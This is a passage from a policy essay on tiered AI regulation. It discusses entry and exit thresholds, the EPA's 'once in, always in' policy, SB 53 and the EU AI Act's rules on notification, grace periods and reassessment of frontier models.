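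The drawback is that a company's duties then depend partly on its past size. In year 5, this company has heavier duties than a competitor of exactly the same size that never reached $75 million. This happens more often when the gap between the entry and exit thresholds is wider, so the gap should be only somewhat larger than the normal fluctuations in whatever the law measures. In 2020 the commission narrowed the gap by raising the lower exit threshold from $50 million to $60 million.

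A waiting period can serve the same purpose. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform leaves the upper tier only after it has spent a full year below 45 million users.

California's SB 53 has neither protection. Because the law uses only the previous calendar year's revenue, a frontier developer with revenues of $520 million, $490 million, $515 million and $480 million in successive years would enter or leave the upper tier every year. Its duty to publish and follow a safety framework would lapse when it left and resume when it returned. An exit threshold of $400 million would keep it in the tier throughout. A lower exit threshold is unnecessary for training compute, since a finished model's total never falls, but capability scores need one. If repeated tests of the same model vary by 5 points either way, a regulator using a single threshold could reclassify the model whenever it reran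 the test.

### Once in, always in

The US Environmental Protection Agency went further in 1995 and made classification permanent, in a policy known as "once in, always in". American law sets stricter standards for a "major source" of hazardous air pollution, meaning a plant that can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Under the policy, a plant that was a major source when it first had to comply with a standard remained subject to it even if its emissions later fell below the threshold.

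The policy was meant to stop plants from reversing their emissions cuts. Suppose a plant emits 100 tons of a pollutant, and the standard requires it to install equipment that removes 95 per cent. Its emissions fall to 5 tons, below the 10-ton threshold. If the plant could then leave the tier, it could run the equipment less and let emissions rise to just under 10 tons, nearly twice its emissions under the standard.

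Opponents replied that the statute defines a major source by its emissions and sets no date after which that status becomes permanent. They also argued that a plant has less reason to make further cuts if they can never free it from the rules. The agency's position has changed with the presidency. It withdrew the policy in January 2018 and codified the change in a 2020 rule that let plants move down at any time. In 2024 it restored permanent status for plants that emit certain persistent pollutants, such as mercury. Congress cancelled that restriction with a resolution that President Trump signed in June 2025, leaving the 2020 rule in place. The resolution also bars the agency from adopting a substantially similar restriction unless Congress authorises it.

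Pollution equipment lasts for decades, so plants can hardly plan around a rule that changes this often. Much of the trouble came from the agency's decision in 1995 to settle the question of exit in a policy memo, which any later administration that disagreed could withdraw with another memo. If an AI law itself specifies whether and how a developer can leave the upper tier, that rule would be harder to reverse.

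SB 53 already contains a permanent classification, perhaps by accident. Its definition of a frontier developer has no time limit, so a company that trained one model above the compute threshold and then returned to small models would keep the label. The label alone would impose little burden, because most duties apply only when the company releases another frontier model.

The pollution example has a close parallel in AI. A model may give few dangerous answers because its developer has installed classifiers that block them. If a regulator moved the model to a lower tier on that basis, the developer could remove the classifiers and the danger would return. A regulator reassessing a model should therefore test it with its safeguards switched off.

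### When a developer knows it will cross the threshold

The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. The Act's preamble explains that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. It does not specify how certain a developer has to be. Erben and colleagues identify six points in a model's development at which the developer learns more about its final compute.

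| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Rough number of parameters and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Estimates based on test runs |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, with a high-confidence estimate |
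| Starting to train | The first day | Actual rate of computation |
| Finishing | 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact total |

One recommendation is to start the notice period when the developer commits the chips. By then the estimate is reliable, but the developer has not yet spent most of the money. Earlier notification would give the regulator more time, but some of the models reported would never be built or would turn out smaller.

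If a developer commits its chips on 1 March, starts training on 10 March and finishes on 10 July, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, five days into the run. The Commission then has just under four months before the model is finished, or less than two if the run lasts two months. By comparison, Bangladesh has had five years of formal preparation and will get three more.

The notification has to include evidence. Erben and colleagues would ask for the number and type of chips, their expected efficiency, the shortest and longest the run is likely to take, and the method behind the estimate. They also mention a proposal that developers predict a model's test results before full training begins. If the predictions were badly wrong, the regulator would learn that the developer did not understand what it was building and could impose further requirements.

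This timetable assumes a single large training run with a clear start. A developer that keeps updating one model may cross the threshold without ever making a large commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the clock could then start when the developer adopts a training plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set time. Post-training can also shorten the notice. A company with a model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP might decide to add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. Because the company already has the design and may need few experiments, it could go from decision to finished model much faster than the table shows.

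### Which duties can wait

Long notice makes compliance easier. A developer that has never run a serious safety evaluation needs to hire people, choose methods and find outside testers. If it rushes, it may produce documents without making its systems much safer. The UN committee reached a similar conclusion about countries, finding that three years was not enough.

A country's graduation can be delayed with little danger, but an AI model may pose risks as soon as it exists. Thieves can copy its parameters once training has made them valuable, and users can misuse it from the day of release. If a law gave developers a year's grace after crossing the threshold, that year could cover most of the time the model was among the most capable in the world.

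Unlike Bangladesh, an AI developer can also wait until it is ready, because it decides when to start a training run and when to release the result. It begins planning the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, and training takes another 2 to 6 months, so it has 5 to 18 months to prepare before the model is finished. An extension for AI should therefore normally postpone the training or the release and leave the duties in place. Waiting would cost a company money if competitors went ahead, but the company could reduce that cost by preparing earlier.

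Different duties also need different deadlines. Protection against theft has to work from early in the training run, dangerous-capability tests have to be complete before release, and incident reporting has to work from the first day of use. An actor can publish a polished safety framework or arrange a yearly audit a few months later with little extra risk.

This reasoning is weaker when the developer did not choose to move up. A regulator might lower the threshold, or the Commission might designate a model that has been on sale for a year. The developer could not have prepared, and customers may already depend on the model. A regulator could reasonably require incident reports immediately, allow a short period for tests and security improvements, and restrict the model during that period only if there was evidence of serious danger. Small companies would benefit most from practical help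 at this point, such as access to a government testing team, much as the UN supports countries before and after they graduate.

### Requests for reassessment

The AI Act lets the provider of a designated model ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after at least six months and with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the model in the upper tier, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Six months is a long time in AI, though much shorter than the three years between UN reviews. Requiring new reasons should prevent providers from repeating a failed argument.

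A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold instead makes its case against upper-tier status when it notifies the Commission. Erben and colleagues point out that this is difficult before training, because the model cannot be tested yet. The provider could compare its design with those of existing models, but that is weak evidence of what the new model will be able to do. It would make more sense for the Commission to treat the model as upper-tier during training and hear the argument once test results are available. The provider would have to protect a model that might prove harmless, but that burden is modest compared with the risk of leaving a dangerous model unprotected.

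A regulator would have good reason to move a model down if new evidence showed that the model is less capable than the regulator thought, or that society can now defend itself against the model's abilities. The release of larger models is a poor reason on its own, although a rising compute threshold would automatically move smaller models down. Borrowing from the UN, a regulator could require the evidence to hold at two assessments six months apart and continue to monitor the model afterwards.

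A regulator would also need a quick way to return a model to the upper tier, because new software tools or a new jailbreak can make an old model more dangerous. The UN's proposed procedure for readmitting countries has four stages of approval and would be far too slow. The Commission's power to designate models on its own initiative would be faster. Neither procedure would help much if the developer had published the model's parameters after it moved down, because users could keep running their own copies. A regulator could therefore let a model leave the upper tier on condition that its developer asks for a fresh assessment before publishing the parameters.
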